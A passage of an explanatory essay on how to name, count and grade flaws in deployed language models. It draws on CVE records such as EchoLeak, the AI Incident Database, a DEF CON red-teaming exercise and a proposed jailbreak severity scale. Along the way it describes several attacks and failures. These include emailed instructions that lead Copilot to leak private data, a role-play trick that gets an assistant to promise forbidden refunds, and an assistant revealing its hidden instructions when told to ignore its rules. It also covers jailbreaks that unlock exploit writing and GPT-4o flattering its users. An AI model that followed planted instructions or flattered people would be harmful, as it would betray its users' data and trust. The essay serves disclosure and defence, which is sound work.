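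Proofpoint, the vendor, is more specific in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), which attributes the scores to a spam engine called MLX and states that all versions of the product are affected. Proofpoint argued that a newer engine, which most customers also used, was not susceptible because it updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The score the researchers modeled was also an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam.

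Proofpoint's remedies left the model unchanged. It recommended a setting that stops messages to nonexistent addresses from bouncing back with the scores attached, and it told customers they could remove the scores from headers. This supports NVIDIA's view that model copying results from unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs. The case also shows that version numbers can be a poor fit for a service that changes constantly. Proofpoint updated its spam rules as often as every five minutes, so a record for each set of rules would have been useless.

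The other case, CVE-2025-32711, is better known as EchoLeak. It concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. An attacker could email someone instructions meant for Copilot, which might later follow them and leak private data while answering that person's question.

In the full record (GCVE, 2025), Microsoft entered "Microsoft 365 Copilot" as the product and a hyphen as the version, and added the tag for exclusively hosted services. The record names no language model, although Copilot relied on models from OpenAI, so it identifies a flaw in a deployed system. That is probably the right choice, since the leak required Copilot to have access to both the attacker's email and the private files. But if Microsoft later put a different model behind Copilot, outsiders could not tell from the record whether to test for EchoLeak again.

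The product name also does little to separate one flaw from another. Three records share the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability": the EchoLeak record; Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a May advisory about Copilot's Business Chat; and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), from June, numbered CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft gives no version in any of them. Each has a different weakness type, but all three types concern the failure to neutralize special elements in text, such as commands.

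Microsoft presumably knows why these are three flaws and not one flaw that came back twice. Customers have to trust Microsoft on this, and on the statement in both 2026 advisories that the problem "has already been fully mitigated".

### Silent updates

A flaw in a hosted model can change while the model's name stays the same. Vendors often offer an alias, a name that points to whichever snapshot they currently recommend. When the vendor points the alias at a new snapshot, every application that uses the alias gets different weights without any change to its code. Requesting a dated snapshot avoids this until the vendor retires that snapshot.

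A vendor can also change a filter, the system prompt or the temperature without changing the weights. When vendor A's assistant refused the stage-play request a week later, the first reporter couldn't tell whether the refusal came from new weights, a new filter or chance.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They used a well-known jailbreak to ask the models 100 questions that they should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. A record that said only "GPT-4 is vulnerable to this jailbreak" would have been true in both months but would have omitted the large drop between them.

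A change in style can also look like a change in ability. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These marks made a program fail the test whether or not the code inside them worked.

That comparison was possible because OpenAI kept both snapshots available under dated names. More recent work looks for changes that the vendor hasn't labeled. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to a company's service and to a reference copy of the weights, and tested whether the replies differed by more than chance would explain. Of the 31 services they checked that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that didn't match the weights Meta had released. So the exact name of an open-weight model doesn't guarantee which weights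 a host is running. The host may have compressed them to save money, for example.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a much cheaper test for repeated use. The test requests a single token and records the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal very small changes to a model. The method needs an interface that shows the probabilities, and not all do. Vendors have a security reason to hide them, since NVIDIA lists such detailed outputs as something that helps attackers copy a model.

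These tests can show that something changed, but not whether the flaw did. A vendor might alter the weights in a way that affects poetry but not the refund play. Still, a registry could use a small daily check to decide when to repeat a larger test. Without the daily check, it would have to repeat the larger test on a schedule, and running 3,000 tries every month would take 36,000 tries a year for one flaw in one product.

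### Fine-tuned descendants

Developers often fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so the resulting model has a different hash and usually a different name and owner.

The CVE program's rule about shared code doesn't settle whether a descendant should have the same number as its parent. The descendant starts with the parent's weights and probably most of its flaws, but the extra training can remove a flaw or make it worse. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that models could become more likely to comply with harmful requests even after training on harmless examples.

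A shop that had fine-tuned vendor A's model on its own customer emails would therefore need to run its own test. The parent's identifier could still serve as a warning, and its list of products that may be affected could reasonably include "descendants of this model, until tested." Using that entry requires knowing which models are descendants, though, and a company that sells a fine-tuned model under its own brand might not disclose that it is one.

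### One DeepSeek flaw or two?

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak from the time of DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A registry could count this as one flaw or two.

In ordinary software, this would normally count as one flaw. A bug that survives an upgrade keeps its CVE number, and someone extends the range of affected versions. Struppek and colleagues describe the DeepSeek case this way, as a known vulnerability that remains unpatched. Customers who moved to V4-Pro partly to escape the V3.2 jailbreak would want it described that way too.

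But an upgraded program keeps its old code unless someone changes it, so an old bug in a new version probably has the same cause. V4-Pro has different weights from V3.2. The jailbreak may work on both because DeepSeek trained them in similar ways, or each model may have its own weakness to that kind of text. Under the counting rule, an authority assigns separate numbers when it isn't sure that two products share the vulnerable code. The test of independent fixes also supports separate numbers, since DeepSeek could train a later version of V4-Pro to resist the jailbreak without changing V3.2.

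V3.2 and V4-Pro also can't share a record just because the same prompt works on both. If the prompt also worked on a rival company's model, that model would have to go in the same record, and the identifier would in effect name the prompt. The two versions seem to belong together because one company is responsible for both and its customers move from one to the other. Those are sensible reasons to group them, but neither concerns the weights.

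Two numbers therefore seem more accurate, though neither could fully close while people still have copies of V3.2 and V4-Pro. But with separate numbers, each new version starts with an empty record. On the day DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a customer who looked it up would have found no known jailbreaks, although anyone with the old prompt could have found one in a few minutes.

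## The failure behavior as the unit

A registry could name each flaw by what the model wrongly does, so that a new version wouldn't start with an empty record. The name might be "promises a refund that the shop forbids", and every wording, technique and model version that led to such a promise would go under it. On the day vendor A released a new model, anyone could look up its predecessor's failures and test for them.

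### Behavior, harm, incident and cause

In the refund example, the behavior is the forbidden promise. Harm is a loss that follows from it, such as the money a customer spends mailing the coat back before the shop refuses the refund. An incident is a single event in which harm happened or nearly happened. The cause is whatever made the assistant make the promise, which could be the model's training, the system message or a missing filter.

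The behavior and the harm can each occur without the other. The assistant could make the promise many times without harm if nobody acted on it. A customer could also lose the same postage through a different behavior, such as the assistant giving the wrong return address.

The reporting system FLARE-AI separates behavior from harm. Reporters state early on whether a flaw has already caused harm, and the system accepts the report either way. Longpre and colleagues, who built it, define an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Under that definition the promise itself might be an incident, whereas other databases would not count it until someone lost money.

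### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

A behavior is only a flaw if it breaks some policy, so somebody has to write the policy and decide whether a reply breaks it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for this, modeled on how software companies handle vulnerability reports. It defines a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent covers what the system is for and how well it should perform, and scope covers its limits, including known problems.

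The vendor would state both in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model's uses, test results and limitations. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise that it wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in 1,000 for any customer with over 100 devices. Wrongly flagging one harmless file in 100 would violate that promise, but a single false alarm wouldn't.

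Cattell and colleagues put the promise in statistical terms because people expect machine-learning models to make mistakes. A report of an easy way to get past a spam filter is valuable, but it is of little use to report that the filter missed one email. Cattell and colleagues also make an exception for failures so bad that a single one is unacceptable.

Someone who finds a flaw submits one or more examples and argues that they violate the card. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behavior is within the card's scope and contrary to its intent. It can also reject the report on the grounds that the examples are unrepresentative. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the vendor. If the report succeeds, the vendor keeps the examples as regression tests and reruns them periodically.

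This would require vendors to describe the whole deployed system, including its filters, and to make promises precise enough for outsiders to check. They would also have to list the problems they can't or won't fix within a year and let a panel overrule them. In return, they could turn down reports about anything they had openly excluded.

### Two days at DEF CON

Hackers tried out the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and replies. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports. The organizers had deliberately put unachievable claims in the model card, so there were many violations to find.

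The reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the reporter gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. To keep people interested, the reviewers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so by the end of the first day the reviewers had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. One participant, annoyed by the rejections and the change in prizes, then demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350.

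The large number of jailbreaks is a reason for caution about opening a record after one failure. Their number would matter less in a registry of behaviors, because fifty jailbreaks that all obtained the same forbidden content would be evidence for one record, although somebody would still have to read all fifty.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes made things up. The model card claimed that OLMo supported all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. In response, the reviewers added a statement to the card that the model wasn't for legal advice.

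The behavior therefore stopped counting as a flaw after the edit, although nobody had changed the model. The edit was still useful, since a warning can stop a careful user from relying on the advice. But if a registry marked the flaw "fixed", people would reasonably assume that OLMo had stopped giving legal advice. The registry would need to keep the old policy and have a separate status for flaws that a vendor resolved by changing its policy.

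The event tested written policies better than it tested independent panels. The reviewers came from the Allen Institute and from the UL Research Institutes, which worked with it on OLMo's safety. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the vendor's side made the decisions.

### Whose policy counts

Cattell and colleagues compare two models to show how much depends on the model card. Meta published an extensive card for Llama 2. Mistral released its model as a base for others to adapt and build into larger systems, and its card is too sparse for the flaw-reporting process. The same behavior could therefore be a reportable flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model.

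This is partly reasonable, because a developer who builds on a base model expects to add the safeguards. But it also rewards vendors that promise nothing, because they can't be held to a promise. To address this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes within its scope even if the vendor never mentioned it. The panel would then consider how severe and widespread the harm is and consult the vendor. It could recommend accepting the flaw or changing the card, or decide that the public should know about the problem anyway.

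Cattell and colleagues do not specify how many users or deployments make a use common. For a hosted model, usually only the vendor has good figures, so the panel would depend on the vendor for evidence about whether to expand the vendor's own scope.

A different problem arises when two shops' policies conflict. If a third shop does give refunds on sale items, its assistant can make the same promise as the first shop's and be right. The flaw is therefore better named "promises a refund that the shop forbids" than "promises a refund on a sale item." The better name works for any shop, but applying it requires knowing that shop's policy. Vendor A may have no view on coats and only want its model to follow the shop's instructions.

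Careful wording helps less with harmful content, because people disagree about what is harmful. The DEF CON reviewers found that the right answer sometimes depended on why the user was asking, which they couldn't know. They also had to deal with material that is illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another, such as certain religious images. Even a single company can treat similar failures differently. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability program. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute their categories too.

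A registry could reduce these disputes if each entry described what the model does and each vendor or shop stated separately whether its policy forbids that behavior. DeepSeek could then have confirmed that a jailbreak worked while denying that it was a vulnerability, instead of answering both questions with "Not Affected". Vendors A and B could share an identifier even if only one of them planned to address the behavior. The registry would still need to require that each behavior break at least one policy, or it would fill up with ordinary replies that somebody disliked.

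### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database has had to decide how to count repeated failures. It began by collecting public reports of harm and near harm involving AI. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three categories:

- An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated.
- An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that hasn't yet happened or that nobody has yet detected.
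- A variant is an incident with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident.

In the blog post announcing the change, McGregor, Paeth and Lam give the example of research showing that small alterations to street signs can fool machine-learning systems. This weakness counted as an issue because nobody had yet exploited it.

Variants exist because editors research and write up each incident by hand, which isn't practical when a system makes the same mistake thousands of times. A variant's identifier consists of a prefix for the database that assigned it, the original incident's number, and a number for the variant. If the first refund report were AIID:9001, a variant of it might be AIID:9001.1.

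The three refund reports might not qualify as incidents. The database's current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), usually treat a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. If the shop's own filter caught the promise, the case would not normally count as near harm either, because near harm requires that something outside the system prevented the damage.

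Suppose all three customers paid to mail their coats back and the shops refused the refunds. A similar case is AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*, in which an Air Canada chatbot reportedly gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led the customer to overpay.

The first refund report would now be an incident, and the second would be a variant of it because it involves the same shop's assistant, the same trick and the same kind of loss. The third involves a different shop's assistant running on a different model, so it would be a new incident linked to the first. If a customer got the promise without mentioning a play, the system and the loss would be the same, but the cause might be different. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link such cases as related rather than as variants if the mechanism differs substantially.

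A variant is therefore much narrower than a failure behavior, and it is also hard to recognize after a silent update. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system to include its interface, tools, data and human operators, so the shop's assistant is arguably the same system after vendor A replaces the model behind it. By the same reasoning, another shop that uses vendor A's model has a different system, even though the weights are identical.

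Software can help editors find earlier cases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes automatically linking new reports to existing incidents with related meanings. But two customers' accounts of the same forbidden promise may be nearly identical even when the causes differ.

### A flaw with no attacker

Users could recognize the flaw in the April 2025 GPT-4o update by the model's behavior, which already had a name, sycophancy. The first two units, the prompt and the technique, don't fit this case, because the model flattered people in all sorts of ordinary conversations without anyone attacking it.

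OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The sycophancy would be an easy case under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, because OpenAI had stated its intent and agreed that the model had departed from it.

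Detecting the problem was harder. The update did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, so they had a name for the behavior, but none of the pre-deployment tests tracked it specifically. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

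Such a test has to distinguish sycophancy from ordinary friendliness. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Some of them presumably want more encouragement than others. A registry could start with clearer failures, such as praising a plan that the user has just described as dangerous, and report how often each one occurs.

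Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the update as a whole probably wouldn't count as an incident, because a general complaint about a product isn't a specific harmful event. If the flattery had led a particular person to make a ruinous decision, that could count. But many users could already see the problem, so it would have been a mistake to wait for such a case before naming it.

### Naming the cause instead

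People who catalog software flaws prefer to identify them by cause rather than symptom, which is why the memory bug in Apache's web server got a separate number from Rapid Reset despite the similar symptom. One entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the list of weakness types used in CVE records, comes close to describing a cause of some language model failures. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

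By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records had this weakness type. One, for DeepSeek-Reasonix, a program by the developer esengine, names the faulty function and its file and lists version 2.53.0 as unaffected. Another is for OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions if a user told it to ignore its rules. That record lists the affected versions but no faulty function or fixed version. It mostly describes a behavior and how to trigger it.

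The refund play may not belong under CWE-1427, even though the customer's words overrode the shop's instructions. According to the entry's guidance, if the core concern is jailbreaking, "the root cause might be a different weakness", which the guidance doesn't identify. The GPT-4o update fits even less well, because its users weren't trying to override anything.

The weakness type also does not settle who should make the repair. According to its entry, the weakness can arise in a product's design, code, training or configuration, or when a developer integrates the model into other software. The shop controls some of these and vendor A controls others.

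Causes are easiest to establish when someone can change one part of a deployed system and test it again. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o is good evidence that the update caused the increase in flattery. At DEF CON, the reviewers discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way, which made jailbreaks easier. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted OLMo to try again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. An engineer could change this setting and measure the difference, much as with an ordinary software bug.

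It is harder to find out which part of a model's training caused a failure. OpenAI first blamed the GPT-4o update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it described several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. One change added a reward (a score that training teaches the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

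To test this properly, OpenAI would have to train models with and without each change. Three changes make eight combinations, and this update included more than three. Outsiders can't run the experiment, but some can offer other explanations. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI did reduce the problem by editing the system prompt, but that doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, because a new instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

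Even a successful experiment of this kind would identify a training decision without locating the fault in the weights. That might be enough for the vendor to avoid repeating the mistake, but it wouldn't let an outsider check whether a rival's model had the same flaw for the same reason.

Some of the facts may be impossible to obtain. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that outsiders often lack technical details and that even a developer's logs can be incomplete. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm wouldn't have happened without the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

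One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and editors can change the label as they learn more. A record of a failure behavior could label causes the same way. If the identifier named the cause, then whenever the best explanation changed, the registry would have to rename the flaw or leave a wrong name in place.

### Broad names and mixed causes

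Names for behaviors can be too broad. A record called "gives harmful answers" would cover nearly every model and never close. A registry can narrow a name until two people who read the same reply would usually agree on whether it counts. "Promises a refund that the shop's written policy forbids" is probably narrow enough. Separate records for refunds on coats and shoes would be too narrow, unless someone found that the assistant treated them differently.

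A well-defined behavior still has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on what people ask. Suppose that 1% of the first shop's refund requests involve a play, and that the assistant makes the forbidden promise in 6% of those and never otherwise. It would then make the promise in 0.06% of all refund requests. That would meet a limit of 0.1% on ordinary traffic, but the 6% rate on requests involving a play would far exceed it. If the trick spread until 10% of requests used it, the overall rate would rise to 0.6% without any change in the model. A record therefore needs to give the mix of requests behind each rate, and a vendor that wants to close the record should have to pass on known tricks as well as on ordinary traffic.

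One behavior can also have several causes. Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes consults an old help page, written when the shop still gave refunds on sale items. Updating the page would stop the promises that come from it, but not the ones that come from the play. With a single identifier, the shop couldn't report that it had fixed one cause and not the other. Under the CVE counting rule, the two flaws would get separate numbers, because the shop can fix the page without fixing the other flaw.

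The registry could begin with one identifier and split it, as CVE authorities can, once someone shows that the causes have separate fixes. But older reports would still cite the original identifier, and someone would have to work out which new identifier applies to each.

The shop doesn't have to wait for that. If it checks each reply for promises of forbidden refunds, it can catch them whether they come from the old help page or the play. Sycophancy is harder to catch this way, because a compliment that flatters one user's business plan can be a fair comment on another's.

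## What a jailbreak severity score grades

Companies and governments want to grade jailbreaks by severity because some could do far more damage than others. One might cost a shop the price of a coat through a forbidden refund, while another might help someone break into a hospital's network. Graders must first decide whether they are grading the wording, the technique, the model or what the model produced. In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak's severity left a leading model unavailable for almost three weeks.

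### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look dangerous. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

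Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that the restriction on cyberattacks lasted only days. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic rejected one researcher's public claim of a jailbreak, arguing that the demonstration didn't bypass the safety classifiers. The dispute may have been partly about what "jailbreak" means. A prompt can make a model say something that its training should have prevented without triggering a classifier that looks for other things, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a jailbreak of the product.

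In a separate report, researchers at Amazon described prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The report led the US government to impose export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

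Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, describes the jailbreak as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and predicted that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

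Anthropic then tested other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can check it by running the same tests.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. An attacker who keeps trying may still get past it, but Anthropic expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help.

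The new classifier changed the deployed system but not the underlying model, so a record that named only the weights could not have included the fix. Whether the flaw is fixed also depends on how it is defined. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The technique now rarely works on Fable 5, but a user who tries it may still get much the same list of vulnerabilities.

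### Four axes and a total

Anthropic concluded that AI companies had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version was public by July 3, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

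Anthropic calls this draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What could change the score later |
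|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do something dangerous that existing tools can't | Better public tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Tests on more tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill with language models to use it | New safeguards, or a more reliable prompt |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Publication |

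The reviewer adds the four scores to get an initial level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests an explanation for these rules. Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, so the total is a rough measure of gain times breadth times ease times availability. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is like multiplying by one, since the logarithm of one is zero. But having no capability gain is like multiplying by zero, which has no logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule for that case.

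The reviewer can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, nobody can fix it soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. This rule stops a vendor from calculating "high" and announcing "medium", but the vendor can still give a low score for capability gain before the level is calculated.

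### One score, several units

Suppose the models from vendors A and B both refuse to look for vulnerabilities in a stranger's software, but comply if the request is part of a play. Model A then finds vulnerabilities that only top experts could find, while model B finds only what a free scanner would. The technique is the same, it may work on just as many tasks, and attackers can learn it equally easily. Yet it would be rated CJS-0 on model B and perhaps CJS-3 on model A. If a registry put one level next to the technique's identifier, that level would be wrong for at least one of the vendors.

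Ease of weaponization also varies by model. In its first outline of the axes, Anthropic gave low scores to jailbreaks that need many retries and high scores to those that work on the first or second try. A reviewer therefore needs a success rate, which depends on the deployed system and the test procedure.

Breadth comes closest to describing the technique alone, but it depends on how finely someone divides techniques. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests, even in unrelated subjects, gets prohibited answers. That definition covers one particular text, while Anthropic, in its June statement, applied the word to a "method" that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, which could include many texts. A researcher who reports "theatrical framing" can claim more breadth than one who reports a single script, and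 a vendor that wants a lower score has a reason to treat the script as the technique.

Discoverability depends on what attackers know. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed. This is reasonable, since more people can now use it, but a registry could also raise a technique's score by describing it in too much detail.

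The rule for raising a level adds another unit to grade, the individual output. If a jailbroken model finds a critical, previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software, a reviewer can raise the level even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. That vulnerability would normally get its own CVE number. Once the software's developer had released a patch and most users had installed it, the main reason for the higher level would be gone, but the jailbreak might still work as well as before.

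Other scoring schemes grade different things. The bug bounty program 0DIN grades a tactic across models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* includes a "blast radius", which rises with the number of models and vendors the tactic affects, and a measure of how easily attackers can reuse the tactic for new purposes. FAR.AI grades a model's safeguards by estimating what a jailbreak costs.

0DIN's approach and Anthropic's can push a jailbreak's severity score in opposite directions. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks the same dangerous ability in ten models. 0DIN's scheme would rate it as more severe because it works on so many models. Under Anthropic's, each vendor could argue that its own model gives attackers little they couldn't get from the other nine. Anthropic had a better argument in the Amazon case, where it said that other models could find the vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. The capability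 gain would be more meaningful if reviewers compared a jailbroken model only with what attackers can get without jailbreaking anything.

The CJS scale also leaves out most behavioral flaws, such as the refund play and sycophancy, because they give nobody an advantage in a cyberattack. Anthropic excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself. Another company might want to keep its prompts secret, and OpsTree REMS has a CVE record for a chat assistant that revealed its hidden instructions. A flaw with a low CJS level may therefore still be worth naming, since the level only measures help with cyberattacks.

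### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use for logging. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 as CVE-2021-44228 and received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

Anthropic describes three hypothetical cases in which a jailbreak leads a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it, so the jailbreak gives attackers something new and gets a higher level. The third involves a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three cases.

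This drop in level must come from a new assessment. If reviewers could never lower a level, a jailbreak that was critical in 2021 would still have to be rated critical today. Presumably the initial level is a minimum only within one assessment, and a later reviewer sets a new one.

The drop to zero is sensible for a vendor deciding what to fix this week, but it doesn't mean that the vendor fixed anything or that the model is harmless when jailbroken. A reviewer would get the same answer from a model that could discover Log4Shell from the code alone and from one that had only been trained on descriptions of it, even though the first might discover the next vulnerability of that kind and the second might not.

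The Amazon report is a real example of this problem. According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them too. This is good evidence that those results gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained from Fable 5 with harder code. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5. The most convincing test of that claim would compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with both Mythos 5 and weaker models on difficult vulnerabilities that nobody had published when the models were trained.

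The type of task is also an argument against CJS-0. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development, which Anthropic calls "high-risk dual use" because attackers and professional testers both do it. By that list, code that demonstrates an exploit looks fairly serious. It looks minor only in comparison with what other models could already do. The government and Anthropic might have agreed on every fact about the Amazon report and still graded it differently.

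### Who decides the level

Anthropic hopes a shared scale will help companies and governments discuss such cases. It plans to use severity to decide how quickly to respond, and says it will begin deploying preliminary defenses against the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. So a researcher whose finding is rated low in severity may wait longer for a fix.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers handle jailbreak reports now, without a severity scale. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the major developers before release, but the developers often dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI also has some stake in the dispute, since finding jailbreaks is part of its business. With a published scale, the two sides would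 at least have to say which axis they disagree about. The scale wouldn't settle the disagreement unless someone other than the vendor could review the score, as the independent panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed with its own CVSS-style rating system, which it proposed in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, and they raise the same problem of units, because a capability gain always depends on the model and on what else is available. Like a CVSS score, such a grade can't serve as a name.

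### Keeping the name while the score changes

A vulnerability can keep its CVE number while opinions about its severity change, since anyone can publish a new score for the same number. The CVSS base score covers properties of the vulnerability itself, which should stay constant. Analysts can then adjust for factors that may change, such as whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability and how an organization uses the affected software. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10, even though it is now trivial to find.

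Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on two other systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, and these estimates change daily. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organization answers a series of questions to decide, for example, whether to patch immediately or wait for the next scheduled update. Two organizations can reach different decisions about the same vulnerability, and its CVE number stays the same if either changes its decision.

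A jailbreak could keep its identifier in the same way, but the CJS scale has no equivalent of a base score. Capability gain determines whether the other axes count, and a tool released by someone else can reduce it to zero. Each level therefore needs a date and a record of the deployed system that the reviewer tested and the tools used for comparison. The registry should also keep earlier levels. Otherwise, a reader who saw "CJS-0" couldn't tell whether the jailbreak had always been harmless or had been dangerous until other tools offered the same capabilities.

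Keeping levels current would take a lot of work because a person has to judge whether a jailbroken model's output would help an expert, whereas a computer can recalculate EPSS every day. One free model that is good at finding vulnerabilities could leave dozens of jailbreaks rated too high at once, and one leaked prompt could leave a jailbreak rated too low. A registry probably couldn't review every jailbreak on a schedule, but it could review one when the technique becomes public, the vendor changes its safeguards, or a much stronger model becomes freely available.

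## A record that links several identifiers

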